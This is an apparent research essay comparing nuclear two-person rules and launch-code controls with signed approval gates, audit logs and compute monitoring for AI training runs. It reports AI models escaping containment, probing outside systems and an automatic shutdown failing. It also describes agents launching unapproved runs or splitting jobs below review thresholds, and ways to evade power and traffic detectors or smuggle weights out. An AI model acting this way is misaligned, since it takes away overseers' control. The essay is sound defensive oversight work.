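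The formula applies when two people check something that comes from outside the pair. If one of them is the wrongdoer, only the other is checking, and the miss rate is p. If both are wrongdoers, nobody is checking.

Members of a missile crew have sometimes failed together. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that on 12 July 2008, three crew members at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota fell asleep in a rest area while they had charge of classified launch code devices. The third person made no difference, because all three were tired at the same time. The Air Force said, in the same magazine's report, that other protections held: the codes stayed in locked containers, guards controlled access to the site, and newer codes had already made these useless.

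NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes* reports that in 2014 investigators found 34 officers had cheated on their monthly certification exams, and that the Air Force eventually decertified 92 missile officers. Such cheating raises both numbers in the formula. Officers who copy an answer without learning the material are worse at spotting errors, and those who copied the same answer are likely to miss the same ones.

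The duty to report can fail in the same way. Blair recounts that a launch officer accidentally fired a gun on duty in the late 1980s, and that members of the squadron, including its commander, tried unsuccessfully to cover it up.

Several Air Force rules can be read as attempts to keep the correlation low, although the Air Force does not describe them that way. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team. The person who controls entry to a no-lone zone may not team up with anyone inside it. The 2013 instruction kept stocks of certain seals away from the people who installed them. Under the 1996 rules, someone who had seen the number used to check a particular missile's memory could not enter that missile's site until the missile's computer had calculated the number and staff had verified it.

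These rules separate people's access and knowledge, but they do much less to prevent shared habits and fatigue, because the members of a crew have had the same training, work the same hours and belong to the same squadron.

### The dispute over eight zeros

The crew has to "enable" a Minuteman before it will respond to a launch command. One of the officers Wiese interviewed compares this to cocking a pistol before pulling the trigger. The dispute is about what a crew needed in order to enable a missile during the Minuteman's first fifteen years.

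Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early to mid-1970s and later founded Global Zero, a movement to eliminate nuclear weapons. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, described a conversation with Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. McNamara was sure he had personally seen to it that locks were installed on the missiles. Blair told him that the locks were there but that everyone knew the combination. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the Air Force that ran the missiles, had set it to eight zeros. Before a launch, crews were supposed to check that nobody had dialled in any other digit. McNamara replied that he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

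In Blair's view, SAC worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock that might interfere with a wartime order. In 1962, General Lemnitzer had raised the same objection to the locks in Europe.

The story attracted press attention in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the military whether it was true. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), which drew on a report in Foreign Policy, the military flatly denied it, saying that a "code consisting of eight zeros has never been used to enable" a Minuteman. Blair quotes the sentence with "enable or launch" instead of "enable".

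According to the blog Commonplace Facts (2020), the military's reply also said that crews must first enable the missile, and that two separate centres must then command it to launch, using codes that the centres do not store. Blair called the reply "misleading at best and disingenuous at worst", complaining that it presented this as the procedure throughout the 1970s and left out a change made in 1977.

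Blair (2015) supports his account with documents. The Minuteman technical manual in force in June 1973 describes a panel with eight small dials that were normally to be set to 00000000. The launch checklist of the time had a step for turning the enable switch but none for entering a code. The March 1978 edition gives a different normal setting, and the checklist adds a step in which a crew member inserts an "unlock code".

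Blair also quotes SAC's official history for 1977, completed in August 1978 and later declassified. SAC's historians wrote that the command needed to end each launch control center's "independent launch capability by removing the launch enable code from the LCC." New panels would then enable a missile only with a code that arrived as part of a launch order.

The SAC history is the best evidence on either side. SAC's own historians wrote it more than thirty years before anyone in Congress asked. If SAC had to remove the enabling code from the centres in 1977, the code must have been there until then.

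The manuals are almost as good as evidence, although the 1973 edition gives the dial setting only for "normal conditions", not for a launch. Blair fills that gap partly from memory, saying that he and thousands of other crew members could attest that the dials stayed at zero during firing. The checklists support his account, since only the later one includes a step for entering a code.

This evidence does not quite prove that eight zeros was "the code". According to the 1973 manual, turning the enable switch made a "secure code" available to the equipment that sent the command. Nuclear Companion describes later consoles on which enabling a missile requires both a secure code held in the panel and an unlock code from outside. If the old panel also held a secure code, the zeros may have been only the resting position of dials that nobody used, and the military's denial could be literally true.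 This is conjecture, and the passages Blair quotes do not settle it. Even if it is correct, the denial would be a poor account of how well the missiles were protected, because the crews would still have had everything they needed to enable a missile.

The accusation is weaker where Blair, according to Nextgov, alleges that the Air Force violated the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 directive on locks. Kennedy's order of June 1962 covered weapons for NATO commands, and a year later the Pentagon was still putting off a decision on locks for Minuteman missiles in the United States. McNamara may well have believed that he had settled the matter, and his outrage in 2004 is good evidence of that belief, but it is poor evidence that anyone disobeyed him.

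Even with the code set to zeros, one rogue officer could not have started a war, because the separated keys and the voting system still required several people to take part in a launch. But these safeguards could not verify that anyone outside the launch centres had ordered it. Officers who agreed among themselves to launch would already have had any code they needed.

### Rivet Save

The 1977 change was part of a programme called Rivet Save and was meant to save money on crews. A former launch officer at Minot recalls the old routine on the blog Rainbow Arc of Fire (2012). Two crews shared each centre on 36-hour tours. One worked the day shift, slept above ground overnight and came back for another day shift, while the other worked the nights. Later a single crew went underground for 24 hours, and its two members took turns sleeping there.

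The saving came from the timetable. A crew used to spend 36 hours away from base to cover two shifts, or about 24 hours at the controls, but under the new system it covered the same 24 hours in only 24 hours away. This cut the time away from base by a third, which matches the reduction in crew numbers that Nuclear Companion reports.

But a sleeping officer cannot promptly detect a wrong act by the other, so the new timetable conflicted with the two-person rule. According to Blair, crews had been breaking the rule in this way all along, and the Air Force had knowingly tolerated it. He cites no document for this, though such a practice would leave few. SAC's historians confirm that the new equipment was meant to prevent an unauthorized launch "while one crewmember slept". SAC was prepared to relax the two-person rule openly once it had a technical gate to replace it.

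In 1977 Blair also published an article with Garry Brewer on terrorist threats to nuclear programmes, which urged the military to activate the Minuteman locks. His 2004 essay mentions the article and then immediately describes the activation of the locks that same year. The SAC history and Blair's own 2015 account both give staffing as the reason for the activation, so it probably resulted from budget pressure rather than the security argument.

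The code and the second officer protect against different things. The code stops two officers who have agreed to launch without an order, which the two-person rule cannot do. It also stops a lone officer whose partner is asleep. But it does not prevent wrongdoing short of a launch, such as copying secret material or letting in an unauthorized person.

The 1996 safety rules reflect this. They allowed one crew member at a time to sleep, but required both to be awake in certain conditions, including when:

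- the container for the materials that authenticate orders was unlocked with the materials inside;
- someone might have compromised a code;
- a seal was broken or in doubt;
- the centre's blast door was open;
- anyone other than the crew was in the room, apart from certain commanders;
- no other centre was sharing control of the missiles.

Both officers also had to authenticate any order to launch. The two-person rule therefore came back into force whenever the code was not enough.

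In his 2008 letter, Blair called it dubious to weaken a basic safety rule for economic reasons and wrote that the officer on watch quite often fell asleep too. The practice continued. Airman (2013), an Air Force magazine, describes an officer's turn to sleep as an ordinary part of the shift.

A code that comes from outside also has to stay secret. Everyone who had ever served on a crew would have known the eight zeros, which went unchanged for years. The Air Force now replaces the launch and enabling codes every year in an operation called Olympic Step. MilitarySpot reports that crews recently began sending the new codes to the missiles from the launch control centre, so maintenance teams don't have to visit each silo to change them.

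A crew that depends on an outside code cannot fire if nobody is left to send it. Blair wrote in 2008 that the military deals with this by spreading the codes among many commanders, so that an attack on the top headquarters would not prevent the whole force from launching. He added that the president's codes are neither necessary nor sufficient to unlock a missile. One of the officers Wiese quotes gives the impression that the president and the crews both receive the codes needed to enable and launch. If Blair is right, the Minuteman lock stops crews from launching without a code from higher commanders, but it does not physically stop those commanders from unlocking the missiles without the president.

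### The president's decision

Under American policy, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle traces this "sole authority" to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper that left the decision to the president. This authority rests largely on policy tradition, with legal support from the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. The Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024.

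The president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons began partly as a check on the armed forces. The Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff approved the July 1945 order to drop the first atomic bombs, and Harry Truman had little part in drafting it. Knight-Boyle thinks this was probably a major reason Truman took control of any further use that August. Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have the decision and that "history had given him this power".

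The checks below the president establish whether an order is genuine. The Air Force's standards call for measures to prevent a deliberate launch "except upon execution of emergency war orders or when directed by competent authority". The two officers in a launch centre compare codes, and neither is responsible for judging whether the war is wise. According to Wiese, the reliability programme weeds out people who would be likely to launch without an order and people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. The Air Force has therefore selected both officers to carry out a genuine order, even if they check independently for a forgery.

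Some descriptions of the chain of command suggest that the Secretary of Defense has to relay the president's order, which might give a second person a chance to refuse. The historian Alex Wellerstein looked into this on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Blair told him emphatically that the secretary wasn't needed, but Wellerstein was never comfortable relying on Blair's word alone.

In November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) held a hearing on the authority to use nuclear weapons. Its chairman said that neither chamber's foreign affairs committee had met on the subject since 1976. Members of Congress have introduced bills to constrain the president's authority. In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with that authority.

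Knight-Boyle's reasons for concern include the time pressure of a crisis and the conduct or health of presidents from both parties, such as their use of strong painkillers, heavy drinking and flippant threats. An officer can lose certification for problems like these, but no reliability programme covers the president. An order from a drunk or badly mistaken president would reach the crews with valid codes, and two alert, well-trained officers would be right to judge it authentic.

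## What approval records can show after a training run

Unlike a missile crew with a launch order, someone who audits a training run afterwards has time to ask whether the approval was wise as well as genuine. The red lines on self-improvement depend on how much a system improves, which nobody can measure until the run has finished. So an approval gate has to rely on a forecast, based on figures such as the number of chips requested, while an auditor can test the new model against the old one.

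Checking approval records after a training run avoids the delays that a gate causes, and a company can start with the hardware it already owns. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a small open-source library that adds these records to common development software. The library's audit trail keeps the approval to start a large training run with the run's data, settings and test results, along with any waivers and the reasons for them. According to the paper, many companies have this information scattered across tracking tools, configuration files and email threads.

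Auditors can also examine the approval process itself. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) expect audits of decision rights, release gates and override controls to cost less and cause less friction than audits of the models. However, they cite a rate of one major model release about every 110 days, so an annual audit could reach an approval after the company has released three more models.

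### Making a record hard to alter

An ordinary log file is weak evidence. As *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) points out, someone can remove, edit or regenerate unprotected training logs after a run and leave no trace. The usual remedy relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that software computes from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data that share one. A company could protect its approvals as follows:

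1. The keyholder signs an approval that names the run, the version of the code and the number of chips.
2. The logging software adds the time and the hash of the previous entry, then computes a hash of the whole new entry.
3. Every hour, say, the company sends the latest hash to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the time.
4. An outside party, such as a regulator, keeps a copy of the hash and the timestamp.

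*Mandato* (2026), a design for logging the actions of AI agents, uses a chain of this kind. In simplified form, the hash of entry n is

h(n) = H(h(n − 1), content of entry n)

where H is the hash function. Suppose someone edits entry 40. Its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. The editor could recompute entry 41 and everything after it, because hashing needs no secret, and could sign the altered approvals again with the keyholder's help. But the last hash would then differ from the regulator's copy.

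Without an outside copy, the chain gives little protection against the people who run the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes this criticism of CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service for its cloud customers. CloudTrail's integrity checks depend on Amazon being honest, so they don't help a customer in a dispute with Amazon.

The outside party doesn't have to read or store much. Software can combine the hashes of many entries in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until a single hash represents the whole batch. Proving that one entry belongs to the batch takes only the hashes along one path through this Merkle tree. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only 3 kilobytes. The technology is well established. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the linking of hashes to work on time-stamping by Haber and Stornetta, and public logs of website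 certificates now use Merkle trees across the internet.

A chain with outside timestamps also exposes backdating. Each entry must have been written after the entry whose hash it contains and no later than its own timestamp. If the head of research in the earlier example backdated an approval for the fine-tuning job at two in the morning, hourly timestamps would place it in a later batch, hours after the job began. The entry would still contain the false date, but an auditor could rely on the timestamp instead.

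The chain establishes the order of the entries and that nobody has changed them since they were made. *Mandato* also claims that an auditor can verify the log's completeness without trusting its operator. That is true of entries someone has made, because deleting one breaks the chain, but a run that nobody logged leaves no gap.

The log also cannot establish that the approver understood the request. An entry whose stated reason is "as discussed" can be hashed just as well as one with a careful explanation. Timestamps can reveal that an approver signed requests in bulk, but a reasonable gap between request and signature doesn't prove that the approver spent that time reading.

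### What a sample can catch

Software can check the signature on every logged run in moments. But a run that did something other than what the keyholder signed for is in effect unapproved, even if its signature is valid. To check for this, auditors read the code, question the approver, or repeat part of the training. These checks are slow, so auditors do them only on a sample of runs. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose repeating random segments of the training.

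Suppose that auditors have a 5 per cent chance of examining each logged run and always recognise an unapproved run when they see one. Their chance of catching a single unapproved run is 5 per cent, and their chance of catching at least one of n unapproved runs is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Unapproved runs in the log | Examining 5% of runs | Examining 20% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% |
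| 20 | 64% | 99% |
| 59 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Auditors who check a random sample of training runs usually miss a single breach, though they find habitual breaches fairly soon. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching one particular run, they would have to examine 95 per cent of all runs. Examining every large run and sampling only the small ones makes more sense.

Auditors can't find a run that is missing from the log by examining the log's entries, even if they check every one. Nuclear inspections had a similar weakness. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts that the original system for checking that states were not building weapons concentrated on the facilities they declared, and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Governments greatly strengthened the system after Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections.

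### Looking for runs that nobody logged

An auditor can look for missing runs by comparing the log with evidence from another source. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that cloud providers calculate each customer's computing from allocation logs, billing records and usage data:

computing used = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

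The simplest check compares the chip-hours a cluster had available with the chip-hours its records account for. It ignores utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If logged jobs account for 6.3 million and idle time and repairs for 0.6 million, somebody should have to explain the remaining 300,000, which is enough to run 1,000 chips for twelve and a half days. But the fine-tuning job at two in the morning needed only 4,000 chip-hours, less than 0.06 per cent of the total, and rounding in the repair records would hide it.

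A company could also hide work inside the hours it declares. If it reports that a job ran at 30 per cent utilization when it really ran at 40 per cent, a quarter of the declared time is free for something else. One answer from Baker and colleagues is to assume that every declared job ran efficiently and credit the company with only the hours it should have needed. But then an honest company with inefficient code can't account for all of its hours.

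Their proposal has six layers of verification, each meant to work largely without the others. One relies on security features inside the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. The other two use separate devices that owners could fit to existing hardware. Network taps would record a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and analogue sensors would measure quantities such as power. The verifier would then look for activity that the declared work doesn't explain.

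A single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it can't keep all the data, and narrow margins of error might require millions of sensors, one on every chip. Baker and colleagues expect that people could get around both the on-chip and off-chip layers until research has advanced substantially. They designed the scheme for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, far more than one overnight job. The layers that rely on people are closer to ready, but a run that an AI agent starts by itself may have no human witness.

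During a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, which gives the site's power use a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software that follows this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations of a site declared to be running inference, meaning the use of finished models, the software detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Only one of the eight disguises they tried worked well, and over a full day the software still detected at least 87 per cent of the runs that used it. In small experiments, that disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train an equally good model.

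In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a related idea with a current probe on a single chip. Kimpson built the detector only from recordings of permitted work, and it flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But it failed badly when training had contaminated the recordings of permitted work. It could then miss hidden training, so a lack of alarms means little unless the auditor regularly tests the detector with known training. The experiment used one small model, and nobody yet knows how the method performs on a large cluster.

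Detecting training is most useful at a site where no training should be happening. A developer's research cluster trains models every day, so the auditor there needs to know whether it did more computing than the log accounts for. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the amount of hidden computing that is consistent with a given power reading. According to Kimpson, the limit becomes much tighter when the auditor can rerun the declared work.

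All of this assumes that the auditor knows where the cluster is. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can find most sites with the equivalent of at least 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips if nobody is trying to hide them. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks much like a hospital's or a hotel's. They also estimate that around a million AI chips have no traceable owner.

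### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

Another way to get a list that the company did not write is to record everything that crosses the cluster's boundary. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway device through which all traffic in and out would pass. It would work in four steps:

1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet's header that a sender could use to hide a message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either.
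2. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The company keeps the contents.
3. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the company has to produce the data behind them.
4. A secure facility repeats the declared computation and checks that it gives data with the same hash.

Optical splitters copy a light signal without electronics. They let each side watch the other's equipment, so the two sides don't have to trust the same processor. This matters between rival states because neither would accept a chip from the other.

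The same sampling arithmetic works much better here. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record, however much traffic there is. Since the gateway makes the list, the company can't leave anything off it, as long as traffic has no other route out of the building.

The storage cost looks bearable. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the company would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost.

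The design still needs testing on real hardware, and it assumes that someone is guarding the site against hidden transmitters. Its largest known leak is through the text that models produce. The secure facility can't reproduce a model's output perfectly, so it has to allow small differences, and a company could hide information in them. In the worst case, with 200,000 chips all serving customers, the company could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days.

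The gateway also doesn't monitor activity inside the cluster. If an agent trains a successor and both stay on the same machines, nothing has to cross the boundary. The verifier could notice the successor only if its output left the site and the declared model failed to reproduce that output.

### When finding out later is enough

Late detection works against breaches that people repeat and can undo, as long as whoever is responsible will still be around to pay a fine. Suppose a company gains $1 million each time it skips an approval and has a 5 per cent chance of being caught. With a fine above $20 million, it would lose money on average by skipping approvals, which is the same reasoning behind parking fines.

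None of this helps much when a single run produces a model that can be copied or act on its own. Cankaya and colleagues describe a link of 100 gigabits per second as typical for the edge of a data centre, and at that speed a one-terabyte model could be copied out in 80 seconds. A quarterly audit would be too late to prevent this, as would an annual one. Even in its worst case, the proposed gateway would lengthen the transfer to more than two days, which is long enough for a daily check but not for a monthly one. Nuclear inspectors had more time. Baker found that every weapons programme they missed at first ended or was discovered before it produced a bomb.

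Continuous monitoring could shorten the delay. If an alarm sounds three seconds into an eight-hour run, someone can stop the run before it produces anything useful. But the alarm in Kimpson's experiment means only that the chip is doing undeclared work, which may be an innocent mistake. Cutting the power at every alarm would sometimes stop legitimate work, a problem that checking afterwards is supposed to avoid.

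## Requiring signatures before a compute scheduler starts a run

If an alarm goes off during a run, someone has to choose between stopping work that may be legitimate and letting a possible breach continue. If the scheduler checks for approval before it assigns any chips, people can make that choice when hesitating would only delay the run. For the check to work, the request must be precise enough for software to test, and the people who sign it must have read it.

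### The run request

In a simple design, whoever wants to start a training run submits a request with these fields:

| Field | What the scheduler compares it with |
|---|---|
| Hash of the code and settings | The files the job is about to load |
| Hash of the starting model | The saved model the job is about to load, if any |
| Hash of the data list | A list of the data files, with a hash for each |
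| Compute cap, in chip-hours | The chip-hours the job has used so far |
| Expiry date | The scheduler's clock |
| Submitter's name | The account that submitted the job |
| Nonce | The scheduler's list of unused numbers |

The settings matter as much as the code, because the same program can run a ten-minute test or a month of training depending on a few numbers someone enters at launch.

Reviewers then sign the whole request, each with a separate hardware key, a small device that keeps the private key inside and signs only when somebody touches it. An intruder who takes over a reviewer's laptop can't copy the private key or touch the device. The intruder could still show the reviewer one request and send the device another, so the device should ideally have its own screen to display what it is signing.

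When the job reaches the front of the queue, the scheduler goes through these steps and rejects the job if any check fails:

1. It hashes the code, settings, starting model and data list, and compares the results with the request.
2. It verifies each signature against a list of the keyholders' public keys.
3. It counts the different keyholders who signed and compares the total with the quorum, the number who must sign.
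4. It confirms that the submitter is not one of them.
5. It checks that the request has not expired and that the nonce is unused, then crosses the nonce off.
6. It writes the request, the signatures and the start time to the log.
7. It releases the chips, counts the chip-hours and stops the job at the cap.

The AI agent's fine-tuning job at two in the morning would have needed a cap of 4,000 chip-hours. That cap would have let the agent use 1,000 chips for four hours but not eight. The request should also name the type of chip, since a newer chip does more work in an hour.

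A run that lasts two months should need more than one authorization. Reviewers who sign partway through can test a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during the run, instead of relying on a forecast. Suppose a run uses 10,000 chips for 60 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours, and each authorization covers 1.2 million. The run then needs a new authorization every five days. If the chips sat idle for two hours at each of the eleven renewals, the company would lose about 1.5 per cent of the run's chip-hours. It could avoid that loss by having reviewers test the checkpoint from day four while training continues on day five, but they would then be approving a slightly older model than the one that continues.

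*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers file each checkpoint's hash with an auditor, then wait ten days at first, and perhaps ninety later, before using the checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing. Training would continue during the wait because, annawang argues, stopping it would give developers a reason to take out fewer checkpoints for testing. This is a good objection to pausing training if approval must be renewed after a set number of checkpoints. It has little force if approval must be renewed after a set number of chip-hours, because saving fewer checkpoints would not postpone the next renewal.

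### Schedulers that already check

Borg, the cluster system on which Google runs its own software, has had a check of this kind for years. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the process. An engineer other than the author reviews the code. A locked-down build system then turns the code into a program and issues a signed certificate that lists the sources and the program's hash. When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller checks it against a policy for that service and starts the job only if it passes. The check applies even to people who have permission to launch jobs. Settings changes go through the same review as code changes.

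Scale does not seem to be an obstacle to requiring signatures. Borg runs hundreds of thousands of jobs on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines.

Google's reviewers approve code for a service rather than a particular job with a limit on its computing, because Google built the check to keep any one employee from reaching user data alone. Once the code has passed, the service's staff can launch it repeatedly. Google makes an exception for "iterative development of machine learning code", which it found does not lend itself to human review before deployment, and relies on other controls for that work. The likely reason is that researchers change a line and run the program again many times a day. A company that wanted two signatures on every experiment would have the same problem, but large runs are much rarer, and their cost already makes people plan them in advance.

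Many other companies run their clusters on Kubernetes, an open-source system. Block's *Kube Policies BinauthZ* says that Kubernetes does not itself verify how a program was built or who signed it. Block, a financial technology company, wrote a plug-in that verifies signatures at admission, when the cluster accepts or rejects a job. Google sells its own version to Kubernetes customers. Its *Deploy only what you trust* mentions, among other dangers, an insider who slips cryptocurrency-mining software into a program. This is quite close to an unapproved training run, since both use an organisation's chips for work that nobody agreed to.

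To serve as approval gates on training, these systems would need a quorum of named reviewers, a compute cap and an expiry date. Adding these features seems to require only ordinary programming.

### Two people to reach the weights

Anthropic has a rule that looks more like the nuclear two-person rule. An employee who needs access to model weights (a trained model's parameters) must use a physical security key, give a justification and get authorization from a second person at the time of the request. Permission expires automatically after a limited period. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this as one of more than 100 new controls, most of them meant to prevent theft.

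Anthropic's rule governs access to weights, not the start of training. A run from scratch starts with random parameters, so it has no existing weights to unlock. A fine-tuning job must read an existing model, so a company could extend this kind of control to cover it. But Anthropic describes a check on employees, and a job that runs under a service account with standing access might never trigger that check.

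The two procedures also address different threats. The US Air Force wrote its two-person rule for people it had already screened and trusted with the weapons. Anthropic's 2025 standard excludes "sophisticated insiders" from its scope and defines them as people who have access to the systems that process weights or can request that access, which includes everyone who would use the two-person procedure. The second approval may still stop a dishonest employee, but Anthropic's stated aim was only to make a thief who takes over one person's account less likely to get the weights.

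### How OpenAI paused training in 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 after its models got around restrictions and reached outside systems. It also could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had critical hacking abilities. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

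Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The largest planned run of that type stayed on hold. OpenAI wanted to do smaller training runs first, test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. It set no numerical threshold for that evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the reporter Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to the blog thezvi, which quotes Heath.

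For its other research, OpenAI reviewed the paused workloads one at a time and let each resume when it met the new requirements. This was in effect an approval gate, operated by people rather than a scheduler. The company described isolated environments, restricted networks and closer monitoring, but nothing that would have stopped an employee, or an agent with an employee's permissions, from starting a run during the pause.

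The pause that OpenAI announced in late September was broader. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that it covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI would resume work once it had validated its fixes and finished more adversarial testing, but it would not continue the run of the model involved and planned to train a new one from the start. In a statement in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and said it expected to have to pause again.

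TechSpot also reports that during the run behind that pause, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. An authorization that expires is a safer default, since the run ends unless someone extends it. With five-day renewals, though, a bad run could continue for days, so a company would also need a working stop button.

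On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines that come closer to a signed request. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* it wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The ideal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the sort that aviation and nuclear power companies have to make. A summary on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the procedure:

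- A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders then review the case. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
- A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

Giving every reviewer a veto sets the strictest possible quorum, since all of them must agree. 卜 reports that OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice, and does not mention any software that would keep the chips idle until the reviewers agreed.

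In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that outside audits of models before deployment would restrain AI companies. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so reviewers would have to rely on judgement under heavy commercial pressure, and companies might carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Westover also argues that blocking deployment may come too late. A gate on training would act earlier, but reviewers would still have only weak safety arguments to judge.

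In October, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with no internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's 23 October account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, is about containment, including offline environments that the company attacked with its own strongest models to find gaps.

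TechSpot reported that by late September, Altman had backed a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development so that safeguards could catch up. But OpenAI decided on both of its pauses itself. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI did not say who ordered the August pause, and it disclosed no technical lock on starting runs. A pause without a lock can work well for as long as management wants it to. Staff follow the instruction, but an agent may keep submitting jobs unless someone also revokes its permission.

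### Cases that strain the design

Any threshold for review invites jobs that fall just below it. Because each request names its starting model, the scheduler can add up the computing behind a model across successive runs:

total(new model) = chip-hours of this run + total(starting model)

If the threshold is 1,000 chip-hours and an agent submits five jobs of 900, each starting from the result of the last, their combined total passes the threshold at the second job. The company would have to reset the total to zero whenever reviewers sign, or every small adjustment to a large model would need signatures. The total also misses distillation, where a new model learns from data that an older model wrote. The data list could record which model wrote each file, but there is no obvious rule for how much of the older model's computing to count. A weekly limit on each team's computing is cruder but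 would restrict both chained jobs and distillation.

In reinforcement learning, a developer can keep adding tasks and training the same model indefinitely, so there may be no moment when one run ends and another begins. The compute cap deals with this reasonably well, since an authorization can expire even if the run has no planned end. The data is harder to approve in advance because most of it consists of the model's own attempts at tasks, which don't exist when the reviewers sign. The reviewers can sign the tasks and the scoring program instead, and require a new signature when someone adds tasks. These signatures give little assurance if the job can fetch other material while it runs. Cutting off internet access, as OpenAI did for security reasons, would also make a signed data list much more believable.

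Google's system has an emergency override that lets a developer start an unreviewed job by setting a flag and submitting a justification. The system then logs a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. A separate check runs at least once a day to look for jobs started this way. Google needs the override because fixing an outage of a live service can't wait for a review, and because the check that blocks unreviewed jobs might itself break.

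Stopping a run should need no signatures. For starting one, it is hard to think of an emergency that would require a large training run within minutes, and a small repair is more plausible. annawang imagines a model already causing damage while the developer has a patched one ready, and would let the auditor release only that checkpoint, for that incident, subject to later confirmation. An override for training could work the same way, with a cap of perhaps 2,000 chip-hours, expiry within a day and an immediate message to every keyholder.

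AI agents can submit more requests than reviewers have time to read. If agents submit 200 requests a day and a careful reading takes five minutes, each reviewer would need nearly 17 hours a day. Reviewers could instead approve a batch, such as any number of experiments on one small model up to 10,000 chip-hours, but then nobody reads the individual jobs. After pausing internal use of a long-running agent, OpenAI reported that its steps could each look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would approve.

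Another option is to have AI do some of the reading. By 2025 Anthropic was using its model Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. But if the same model writes the code and summarises it for reviewers, the summary may omit problems the model missed when writing, just as two officers with the same training may miss the same problem.

Agents also complicate the rule that submitters may not approve their own jobs. A researcher who asks an agent to submit a job and then signs the request would pass a check that only compares account names. The scheduler has to identify the person who started each agent and treat that person as the submitter. If one agent started another, the scheduler has to trace the chain back to a human.

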